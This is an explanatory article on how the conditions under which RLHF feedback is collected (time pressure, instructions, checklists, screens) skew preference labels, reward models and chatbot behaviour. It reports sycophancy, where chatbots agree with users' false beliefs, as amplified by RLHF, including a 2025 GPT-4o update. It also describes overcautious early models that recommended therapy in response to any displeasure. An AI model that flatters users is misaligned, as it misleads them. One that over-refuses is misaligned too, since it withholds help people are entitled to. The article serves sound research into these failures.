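# How the conditions under which human feedback is collected shape what models learn

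## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of what those models write. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is kind. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF in 2022 to make InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call it a central framework for aligning language models with human preferences, and warn that the feedback is noisy and subjective.

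The people who give the judgments, known as raters, may be paid contractors, volunteers or ordinary users of a product. Their choices can change with the screen they use, the instructions they get, the pace they work at and any pay or other reward they receive. Standard training has no step that separates raters' preferences from the effects of these conditions, so the model can learn both.

### One label, from the screen to the model

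Suppose a rater reads the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" and two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that the starch recrystallises. Answer B gives the same explanation in five bullet points and adds a storage tip. The rater clicks on A, and the click becomes a preference label, a record of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater chose. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. Anthropic's early rating screen for its Claude models had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Almost every developer reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

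The label then joins many thousands of others, and the developers fit a reward model to them. This is a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the formula predicts that raters choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

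Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share p of raters chose A, the best-fitting gap in reward is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 1.0 for a share of 73%. Most pairs get only one or a few labels, so the reward model has to generalise from features that many answers share, such as length, tone or bullet points. Its only input is text, so if the hour, the pay or the page layout affected raters' choices, the fit can account for that effect only through features of the text.

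In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty from the scores, and this penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point. It is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If r is an answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then at the ideal end point of training, the answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

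With a small β, small differences in score become large differences in behaviour. Suppose that, of the two answers about bread, 48% of raters choose the bulleted one when unhurried and 53% choose it when in a hurry, because bullet points are easier to skim. The fitted score gap in favour of bullets moves from −0.08 to +0.12. If the language model was at first equally likely to write either answer, and β is 0.1, the bulleted answer's share of the two rises from 31% to 77%, so a five-point change in the labels produces a 46-point change in the output. Real training stops short of the ideal end point and real reward models fit imperfectly, so the exact figures will differ, but the effect generally runs in the same direction.

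Anthropic's researchers encountered this kind of exaggeration early on. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that gave the same overdone replies to all remotely sensitive questions, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers attributed this to over-optimisation for harmlessness. They found it unsurprising given how they had collected the data, because the models had never learned what a sophisticated answer to a harmful request might be like beyond the first turn of a conversation. Training on a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

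### Collection conditions

A collection condition is anything about the situation in which a rater gives feedback, other than the item being judged. Six kinds matter most here. The screen is the layout, including how many questions share a page and which buttons are available. Instructions include the written guidelines and their worked examples. Time covers both deadlines and the pace a rater settles into. Pay covers the rate and whether raters are paid by the item or by the hour. Order is what the rater judged before the current item. Delivery is how the answer reaches the rater, for instance word by word or all at once.

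A collection effect is a systematic change in labels caused by the conditions of collection. Random error, by contrast, tends to weaken a majority without reversing it. If one rater in ten clicks at random, a 73% majority for A falls to 71% and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.89, but A still wins. Collecting more labels also reduces chance variation. With 100 labels on a pair, the observed share typically differs from the true one by four or five points, and with 10,000 labels by less than half a point. More labels don't reduce a collection effect. If rushing raters shifts the share by five points, the shift is the same with 10,000 labels as with 100.

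In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) let the preference probability depend on the rater's state, then average over the states that occur in the data, because the reward model fits that average. Influences that are independent and centred on a stable preference average out, but those that persistently push one way remain, even if every rater works alone. The paper proposes a hypothesis, and whether strain on raters moves labels in this way is an open question, but the averaging argument holds for any condition that has a consistent effect.

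Preference datasets rarely contain enough information to check how the conditions of collection affected raters' judgments. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a typical dataset holds the prompts, the answers and the choices, often with timestamps and sometimes with an identifier for the rater. Time on task, breaks, workload and the items a rater saw earlier are usually missing. An analyst can reconstruct the order of a rater's work only if the dataset includes both timestamps and identifiers. The company has documents showing the screen and the instructions, but they are not part of the dataset, and the usual fields don't record what a rater earned or how the answer appeared.

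*Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on data labelling (Beck, 2025), separates the influences on labels into stable traits of the raters, such as age, political orientation and first language, and collection conditions, such as task design, order and payment. Beck cites a study in which conservative raters flagged text in African American English as toxic more often than others did, and racist language less often. Raters bring their traits to every task, so a developer who wants a different mix of traits must recruit different people, but the developer can change the conditions right away and keep the same raters.

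Pay affects both how people work and who accepts the job. Beck warns that studies of wages can mistake a change in the pool of raters for a change in their behaviour. Experimenters avoid this by recruiting one pool and assigning its members to conditions at random. Outside experiments, the influences occur together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model to an existing set of labels and finds that the item, the rater and the context jointly shape both accuracy and disagreement.

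### What survey research predicts

Survey researchers were studying effects of this kind decades before anyone trained a chatbot. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that the survey findings should carry over because a labelling task is much like a web survey, in which a person reads a prompt and clicks one of a few fixed answers. Many of the predictions rest on an older theory from Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, which divides answering an attitude question into four steps. The respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs and feelings, forms a judgment from them, and fits the judgment to the options on offer. Similarly, the rater comparing the two answers about bread has to interpret "better", recall some idea of a good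 explanation, weigh the two texts, and click one of two buttons. The conditions under which feedback is collected can affect any of these steps.

Doing all this properly is tiring, and many people satisfice, meaning they give an answer that is good enough to finish the task instead of working out the best one. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents did not read every option in a list, and others in which shortcuts grew more common as surveys grew longer. Respondents also tend to skip instructions, especially when they think they already understand the question. For preference labels, this predicts that tired or hurried raters will rely on features they can see quickly, such as length, more than on those that take longer to notice, such as a factual error in the fourth sentence.

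Wording and order affect even people who try hard. People choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", though the two are equivalent. An earlier item can also change the standard for judging a later one, in either direction. Other people look shorter next to a very tall person (a contrast effect), while one unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical too (an assimilation effect).

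Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, gathered evidence that people often construct a preference while they answer instead of reporting one they already had. In preference reversals, for example, people pick one option in a direct choice but rate the other higher. If two equivalent ways of asking produce opposite answers, it is hard to say which one recorded the preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this to feedback data in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They argue that RLHF assumes that each person has a preference over the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining many labels recovers the truth when people disagree. The first assumption can fail on value-laden or unfamiliar questions.

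One can reply that unstable preferences are still informative. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument when a person weighs real considerations differently on different occasions. They reject it when the person had no view at all, or when the answer changes with the question's wording or the order of presentation, since the model should not learn those effects. They also concede that the usual assumptions plausibly hold for the many RLHF tasks with clear differences in quality. How feedback is collected should therefore matter most for close calls and contested values, and little when one answer is plainly wrong.

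These remain predictions until each effect is tested on labelling tasks, which differ from surveys. Survey respondents mostly describe themselves and stop when the questions run out, while raters judge texts and repeat nearly the same task until they decide to quit. At least one worry from surveys did not carry over in a test that Eckman and colleagues report. Some survey researchers fear that having a "don't know" button makes people more likely to stop thinking, but when experimenters gave the button to half of a group of raters, fewer than 3% chose it and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same.

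### Feedback collection as survey design

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting feedback for RLHF is itself survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines human judgments. They argue that it is also content moderation, because the result determines which outputs a model may produce. They focus on two decisions, whom to hire as raters and what to tell them. Raters learn in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, and developers then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain. The authors conclude that this produces a highly constrained standard of conduct rather than the free and varied preferences that the method's name suggests.

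Researchers who assessed current feedback pipelines as surveys found that they fall short on several established standards, including construct validity (whether the question measures what it is meant to measure) and a clear definition of the population whose views the data should represent. To see how much an outsider can learn, the researchers read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They judged the disclosure insufficient for any meaningful evaluation of whether deployed systems reflect a plurality of views. Their review cannot show what OpenAI's staff recorded internally, and it does not cover other laboratories.

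Lambert's account suggests that the problem is wider. Buyers and vendors of human feedback agree on detailed instructions for every task, but outsiders normally don't see them. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Very few open models come with their human preference data and an explanation of how the developers collected it; Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Even published instructions may apply to only part of the data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) recounts that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and revised their instructions during the project.

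Since 2014, pollsters in the American Association for Public Opinion Research's transparency scheme have agreed to disclose the wording and order of their questions and how they recruited respondents. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) lists what machine-learning pipelines still lack by comparison, including routine pretests of the labelling task and records of how long each item took.

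### Three claims that need separate evidence

Inferring "the model is biased" from "raters were in a hurry" involves three claims, and each can be true while the next is false. With so little on record, it is easy to skip the steps in between.

One claim is that the conditions under which raters work change the labels they give. The cleanest evidence is an experiment in which raters from one pool judge the same items under randomly assigned conditions. For example, if hurried raters choose the bulleted answer more often than unhurried raters do, by more than chance would explain, the claim holds for those items and those raters.

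A change in how raters label answers does not necessarily affect what a trained model learns. Suppose raters favour whichever answer is on the left, and the software places answers left or right at random. This changes individual labels, but the reward model cannot learn the preference as a feature of good answers because position is unrelated to anything in the text. The preference acts as noise and narrows the gaps between scores. If time pressure makes raters prefer bullet points, however, the reward model can learn that preference because bullet points are in the text. To show that a model has learned such a change, researchers have to train models on labels from each condition, keeping the items and training procedure the same, and compare what the models do.

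Finally, an evaluation can miss the effect of how the feedback was collected. If raters were hurried, the model may have picked up effects of their hurry that its developers would notice at once by testing it on labels from unhurried raters. But developers commonly set aside part of the training data for testing, and those labels were produced in the same hurry.

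## Why a test set collected the same way can miss the problem

Developers test a reward model on held-out labels by counting how often it gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. If those labels were collected with the same screen, instructions, pace and pay as the training labels, they form a same-process test set. Such a test measures how well the model predicts choices made under those conditions. It contains no choices made under other conditions, so it can't show what the same people would have chosen with more time or a different screen.

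### A worked example

In this invented example, every pair contains one accurate and one inaccurate answer. The accurate answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. When it is longer, 90% of raters choose it, hurried or not. When it is shorter, unhurried raters still choose it 80% of the time, but hurried raters do so only 40% of the time, because many of them pick the longer answer.

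The table gives the share of raters' choices that two simple models predict correctly. One model always picks the longer answer, and the other always picks the accurate answer.

| Source of the test labels | Always prefers the longer answer | Always prefers the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters | 75% | 65% |
| Unhurried raters | 55% | 85% |

The length model matches 90% of the hurried labels in one half of the pairs and 60% in the other, which averages 75%. A developer who had only hurried labels would pick this model. No model could beat 75% on these labels, because the length model already picks the majority choice in both kinds of pair, so the developer would have no reason to look for a better one. The unhurried labels reverse the ranking. Using them is a cross-condition test, which evaluates models on labels for the same items collected under a different condition.

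Labels from unhurried raters aren't necessarily the correct ones. If a product's users skim, hurried raters may represent them better, at least on questions of style. Developers have to decide which conditions the labels should represent, and a high score on a test set collected the same way as the training data doesn't show that they chose well.

The example is also an easy case, since half of its pairs set length against accuracy. In real data, good qualities tend to occur together, and pairs that separate them can be rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how this affects test accuracy. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions, and labelled pairs by a formula that gave instruction-following three times the weight of truthfulness. They then trained reward models on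 sets in which the correlation between the two qualities ranged from 0 to 0.9 (it is 0.63 in the full dataset). As the correlation rose, accuracy on held-out pairs with the same correlation fell from 69.3% to 67.6%, while accuracy on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better fell from 64.5% to 57.8%.

### How a model learns a condition it never sees

No text in the example mentions hurry, but a reward model can still learn its effect by changing how much it values things that are in the text. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of a bonus a for being the accurate one and a bonus l for being the longer one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives two equations for the hurried labels:

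a + l = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

a − l = ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41

The solution for the hurried labels is a = 0.90 and l = 1.30. For the unhurried labels, the second equation becomes a − l = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, which gives a = 1.79 and l = 0.41. Hurry halved the value of accuracy (a) and roughly tripled the value of length (l).

Real reward models do overvalue features of this kind. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and compared the choices of four reward models trained on this collection with the majority vote of three people. On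 jargon, the models disagreed with the people in more than half of the pairs. On lists, they disagreed in only about 15%, because people liked the lists too. Across five features, the presence of a feature correlated on average +0.36 with the model's choice and −0.12 with people's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that models can turn a mild skew in the labels into a strong preference. They didn't investigate what caused the skew, so their results concern what models learn from labels, not how collection conditions change them. They also found that a standard score can miss the problem. When they trained the models further on examples that penalised these features, the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but the average score on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, hardly changed.

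A model can also infer the condition from the item itself. Suppose a developer collects one batch of labels on answers from an old chatbot, then shortens the deadline and collects another batch on answers from a new one. The data doesn't record the deadline, but a model can infer it from the chatbot's style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on new texts, compared with 20% for guessing. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3%. It was still 93.0% when the researchers told the models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting. Topic and date can also identify a batch, for example if all the prompts about an election come from one month.

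Raters who write text leave traces as well. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found that a language model could often recognise a question-answering dataset's most prolific annotators from their questions alone. It did much worse on a far larger dataset with 380 annotators. Some differences between batches are barely detectable. When one model wrote texts under different sampling settings (the rules for picking each next word), Sun and colleagues could tell them apart with at most 59.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

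Recognising the batch helps a reward model only if the model uses it to change the gap between the two answers' scores, since adding the same amount to both has no effect. The model can do this by learning to give length more weight on prompts or answers that resemble the hurried batch. It then reproduces the hurried judgments on those items and the unhurried judgments elsewhere.

### Training fits the average

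Let c stand for a collection condition, w_c for the share of labels collected under it, and r_c for the scores that describe raters' choices under it. The probability that a rater chooses A under condition c, and the average over all conditions in the dataset, are

P_c(A preferred to B) = σ(r_c(A) − r_c(B))

P̄(A preferred to B) = Σ_c w_c · P_c(A preferred to B)

If the model predicts that raters choose A with probability q, its expected training loss on this pair is −P̄ ln q − (1 − P̄) ln(1 − q), which is smallest when q equals P̄. The individual P_c affect the loss only through their average, so two datasets with very different conditions but the same average would train the same model. A real reward model shares its parameters across many pairs and can't match every average exactly, but it is still trained to match them.

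Suppose that 20% of the labels on a pair come from hurried raters, and that hurry shifts their choices by 15 percentage points. The average then shifts by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, and on an evenly split pair it typically falls to 3 points after about 280 labels. Collecting more labels the same way reduces the chance error further but leaves the 3-point shift unchanged.

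Raters who share conditions also provide less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, assuming a correlation of 0.1 between the labels within a group. Together, these raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels. Whatever its value, it makes the 3-point shift harder to estimate but does not change the shift itself.

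In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the objective that raters were told to apply. They proved that standard reward learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a term from voting theory for the average probability that an answer beats another from the pool. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to assign any score to any answer.

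In a Borda count, each comparison counts equally, however strong the rater's preference. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, valuing it 1 unit more than B, and 30% strongly prefer B, valuing it, say, 10 units more than A. On average, raters value B 2.3 units more, but A wins 51% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A higher. The same thing happens if the two groups are the same people working under different conditions. If most labels come from hurried raters who slightly prefer the smoother answer, those raters can outvote unhurried raters who noticed that the smoother answer recommends a dangerous dose.

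Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, under a mild technical condition, the learned ranking agrees with the ranking by average value if hidden context only adds random variation that has the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers. In general the two rankings can differ, and they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

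### Four situations

What a held-out test can reveal depends on how the condition is distributed over the dataset.

If the condition is constant, every label in the example comes from a hurried rater, so a held-out test can show only how well a model predicts hurried choices. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because hurried raters will judge those too. Collecting more labels only gives more precise estimates of the same 75% and 65%.

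Testing with new raters can reveal how much a model depends on the habits of particular people, which a random split can hide. Geva and colleagues compared ordinary random splits with splits in which the test questions came from people who had contributed nothing to the training data. On one dataset, accuracy was lower for all five groups of new question writers, by up to 23 points. But new raters who get the same deadline are also in a hurry, so testing with them can't detect a habit that the deadline produces in nearly everyone.

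Agreement between raters can rise as the quality of their judgments falls. In the example, agreement first falls along with quality, from 75% of pairs on average for two unhurried raters to 67% for two hurried ones. But if a tighter deadline made raters rely on length so heavily that only 10% chose the accurate answer when it was shorter, agreement would rise to 82%. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality would then choose the tightest deadline of the three.

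The problem is somewhat smaller when the condition varies but nobody records it. With equal numbers of hurried and unhurried labels, the accurate answer wins 60% of comparisons in which it is shorter. The accuracy model now scores 75% on the test and the length model 65%, so the developer picks the better of the two. That ranking reverses once hurried labels exceed three quarters of the total. Even with the equal mix, a fitted reward model gives length a value of 0.90, more than twice the unhurried figure of 0.41, and the developer has nothing in the test to compare this with.

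Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a real dataset of this kind, Anthropic's public preference data. It combines comparisons in which raters were asked to choose the more helpful answer with others in which they were asked to choose the less harmful one. That instruction is a collection condition, but a reward model trained on the combined data does not receive it as input. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, a model trained only on the helpfulness labels for 52.4%, and the combined model for 25.1%. On held-out helpfulness labels, the combined model was 68.2% accurate and the helpfulness model 72.6%, a difference that gives little indication of how the models score answers to jailbreaks.

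As a remedy, they propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. From this they calculate how much of the variation in score the text explains. In one version of the method, the figure was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. A low figure can be a sign that something unrecorded is affecting the labels, but it doesn't show what, and ordinary disagreement between raters lowers it too. A condition that never changed during collection wouldn't lower the figure, because it causes no variation.

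Once the developer has recorded the condition for each label, they can split the held-out labels by condition and see that the length model scores 75% on hurried labels and 55% on unhurried ones. This comparison is fair only if the developer assigned both raters and items to the conditions at random. The developer can also give the condition to the reward model as an input during training, then set it to "unhurried" when using the model.

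Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried this approach on Anthropic's data, with the rating objective as the recorded condition. They used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels, so that helpfulness prompts also had harmlessness labels and harmlessness prompts also had helpfulness labels. When the objective was unrelated to the type of prompt, three kinds of reward model were 61–66% accurate on the original combinations of prompt and objective and 60–64% accurate on the added ones.

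Recording the condition isn't enough when the condition is correlated with the content of the items. Suppose hurried raters judge all the coding questions and unhurried raters judge all the medical ones. The dataset then has no unhurried judgments about code, and a difference between the two sets of labels could come from the deadline or from the subject. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this case by gradually increasing the correlation between the objective and the type of prompt. The table shows the accuracy of two of their models, both given the objective as an input. The more elaborate model has an extra training step that discourages it from using the type of prompt as a clue to the objective.

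| Share of training data with the original combination | Simple model, same combination | Simple model, crossed | Elaborate model, same combination | Elaborate model, crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 68.4% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 68.4% | 53.5% |

As the tie tightened, accuracy rose on the kind of items a same-process test would contain, but on crossed items it fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. When the tie was complete, the elaborate model did better than the simple one on familiar combinations but slightly worse on crossed ones, so a developer using the ordinary test would have chosen it for the wrong reason. Its training method helped only when some crossed examples were available, even if they made up just a tenth of the data.

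The data lacked what researchers in causal inference call overlap, which requires every kind of item to have some chance of appearing under every condition. Overlap is easily lost when people rate answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. A model trained on their choices can't easily learn whether jargon suits the question or the person who asked it.

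### Optimisation enlarges the shift

Training a chatbot against the reward model makes these errors larger, as it did with the two answers about bread. Suppose again that β is 0.1 and that the chatbot is at first equally likely to write the short accurate answer or the long inaccurate one. At the ideal end point of training, a chatbot trained on the hurried labels writes the accurate answer less than 2% of the time, and one trained on the unhurried labels writes it almost always. Training has widened a 40-point difference in the labels to a difference of about 98 points in the output.

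Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in general. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but the result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let p be the share of answers with the feature before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the answers that have it, m₀ the average over those that don't, and m the average over all answers. Then

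change in the feature's share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / m

The feature becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀, so optimisation only amplifies a bias already in the reward. If the chatbot almost never shows the feature initially, p(1 − p) is close to zero and moderate optimisation changes little. When the KL penalty is strong, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to predict whether the feature will become more common. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight, so a few agreeable answers with extreme scores can make a chatbot more sycophantic even if the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

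A similar result holds for best-of-N sampling, in which the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny shift can have a large effect if it reverses that order. In the example, the order reverses when hurried labels pass 75% of the total. At 74%, the accurate answer wins 50.4% of the comparisons in which it is shorter, and at 76% it wins 49.6%. With 16 answers per question, an idealised system would return the accurate answer almost every time at 74% and almost never at 76%.

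Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to a separate set of answers. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted.

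This experiment starts from finished reward models, so it doesn't show which raters or conditions produced the tilt. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that raters who wrote the prompt themselves produce more sycophantic rewards than independent raters do, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will prefer answers that repeat it.

Optimisation also leads the chatbot to write answers unlike those the raters judged. The reward model predicts preferences less accurately on these answers than on its training distribution, a difference that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward-model generalisation gap. A held-out set contains answers from the training distribution. If hurried raters slightly favoured length among answers of 100 to 300 words, testing on that set gives little information about how the reward model will score a 900-word answer, yet training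 may push the chatbot towards answers of that length.

In 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that feedback from users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Before the launch, the company's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Their approval was weak evidence against sycophancy, because people who enjoy being agreed with would also have liked a sycophantic model.

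## Instructions: examples and checklists that raters copy

People who produce training data usually start from a page of instructions with a short description of the task and a few examples. The examples show workers what the developers want, but workers may also copy the examples' phrasing. A checklist can have a similar effect on people who judge answers, because it lists what to look for.

In the most detailed study of copying, *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 English language-understanding benchmarks with the items that crowdworkers then wrote. The crowdworkers wrote questions and did not choose between chatbot replies, so the study applies to preference labels only by analogy.

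### Questions that follow the examples

For each benchmark, the researchers read the examples in the instructions, looked for recurring sequences of two or more words, merged close variants and kept the most frequent pattern. On average, 72.7% of a benchmark's instruction examples contained this pattern. The pattern also appeared in 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items.

DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning about short texts, is typical. In its instructions, 70% of the examples asked how many field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns there were, as did 62.5% of the questions workers wrote. Workers exaggerated the pattern in Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a phrase refers to. About 36% of the examples asked for a name, but 57% of the training questions did.

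To check whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about a duration, Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the benchmarks, from instructions either with or without examples. The share of duration questions that used "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the share of questions that asked for a name was 32% with examples and 8% without. The task therefore explains part of the pattern, and the examples seem to explain much of the rest. Only ten people took part, so the percentages are rough.

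### Splitting the test set by pattern

The problem is hard to see because 59% and 62% are so close. Benchmark test sets are usually collected the same way as the training sets, so a habit that workers picked up from the instructions appears in both. Of the 13 benchmarks that had both sets, ten showed a difference of less than four points in the pattern's share. A model that handles only the favoured kind of question well can therefore still get a good score.

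Parmar and colleagues showed the weakness by scoring test items with the pattern separately from those without it. They did this for seven benchmarks, training models either on pattern items alone or on all items. The table shows average F1 scores, which measure the overlap between a model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training items | Model size | Test items with the pattern | Test items without it |
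|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern items only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 |
| Pattern items only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All items | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 |
| All items | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The lower half of the table suggests that the gap between the last two columns is not mainly due to items without the pattern being harder. Adding training items without the pattern raised the base models' score by ten points on test items that also lacked it and by half a point on those with it. On DROP, a model trained only on pattern questions scored 75.7 on such questions and 31.8 on the rest, while a model trained on all questions scored 76.0 and 78.9.

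The table slightly overstates the large models' advantage, because only the base averages include DROP. Without DROP, the base gap after pattern-only training is 8.6 points instead of 13.7, still nearly twice the large models' 4.5. Size helped less in BART, a second model family. After training on all items, its base and large versions both scored 4.9 points lower on items without the pattern than on items with it.

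Even with full training data, a model's overall score can depend heavily on the mix of test questions. The base model scored 86.7 on Quoref's name questions and 73.1 on the others. Since 60% of the test questions ask for a name, its overall score is about 81. If only 8% asked for a name, as with the questions from students who saw no examples, the same model would score about 74.

The study looked only at word patterns, so the items "without the pattern" may share subtler habits. Most of the benchmarks test question answering. The models date from 2022 or earlier and had at most 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about today's chatbots. However, the ordinary test missed the gaps for a reason that doesn't depend on the model and would apply to a much larger one.

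### Checking for errors before giving a score

A rater who only chooses between two answers can't copy wording from the instructions, but can still adopt their criteria. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), two separate groups of crowdworkers rated the same chatbot answers from 1 to 5. One group used whatever criteria they thought important. The other first checked each answer for listed errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements, and then gave an overall score.

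The overall scores of people who had used the checklist correlated more closely with the error marks than the scores of people who hadn't, for almost every type of error. The researchers call this priming. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the checklist group's scores were correlated with marks the same people had made, while the other group's scores were correlated with marks made by strangers. A checklist user who wrongly believed that an answer contained an error would mark the error and lower their own score, but their mistake wouldn't affect the other group's scores.

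The average scores don't have this problem, and they changed only slightly with the checklist. Raters without the checklist scored Falcon 40B just ahead of MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Raters with it reversed the order, giving Falcon 3.66 and MPT 3.77. In a second experiment, the two groups ranked five models the same way, apart from one tie. A checklist may change which answers win without much changing how models rank.

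Listing a type of error also doesn't mean that raters will find it. When Hosking and colleagues prompted models to write assertively, crowdworkers marked 2.2% of the answers as factually wrong, although the instructions told them to look facts up. The researchers checked a sample themselves and found errors in 24.6%. For answers written in a cautious tone, crowdworkers marked 7.1% as wrong and the researchers found errors in 12.5%. A checklist that gives factuality more weight in the overall score therefore also gives more weight to how confident an answer sounds.

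Some real preference datasets are collected with checklists like this. Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open NVIDIA dataset, raters scored each answer on five listed qualities before ranking the two. Scoring first may well make the rankings more careful, but we can't tell how much the list changed them without a comparison group that ranked the same answers straight away. These guidelines are at least public. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) points out that when guidelines are unpublished, it is hard to trace how a particular one affected the labels.

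### What the checklist contains

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a bad checklist can make raters' judgments much less accurate. Its rubrics are short lists of yes-or-no criteria, each written for one prompt. Two experienced raters compared 100 pairs of answers using rubrics written either by people or by Google's Gemini model. Their choices matched the benchmark's preference labels 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% with Gemini's, where guessing would give 50%.

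Changing the rubric reversed the choice between responses to one of the benchmark's prompts, a request for a fetishistic description of a real celebrity. The human-written rubric required a refusal, but the refusal lost under a model-written rubric that required the requested details.

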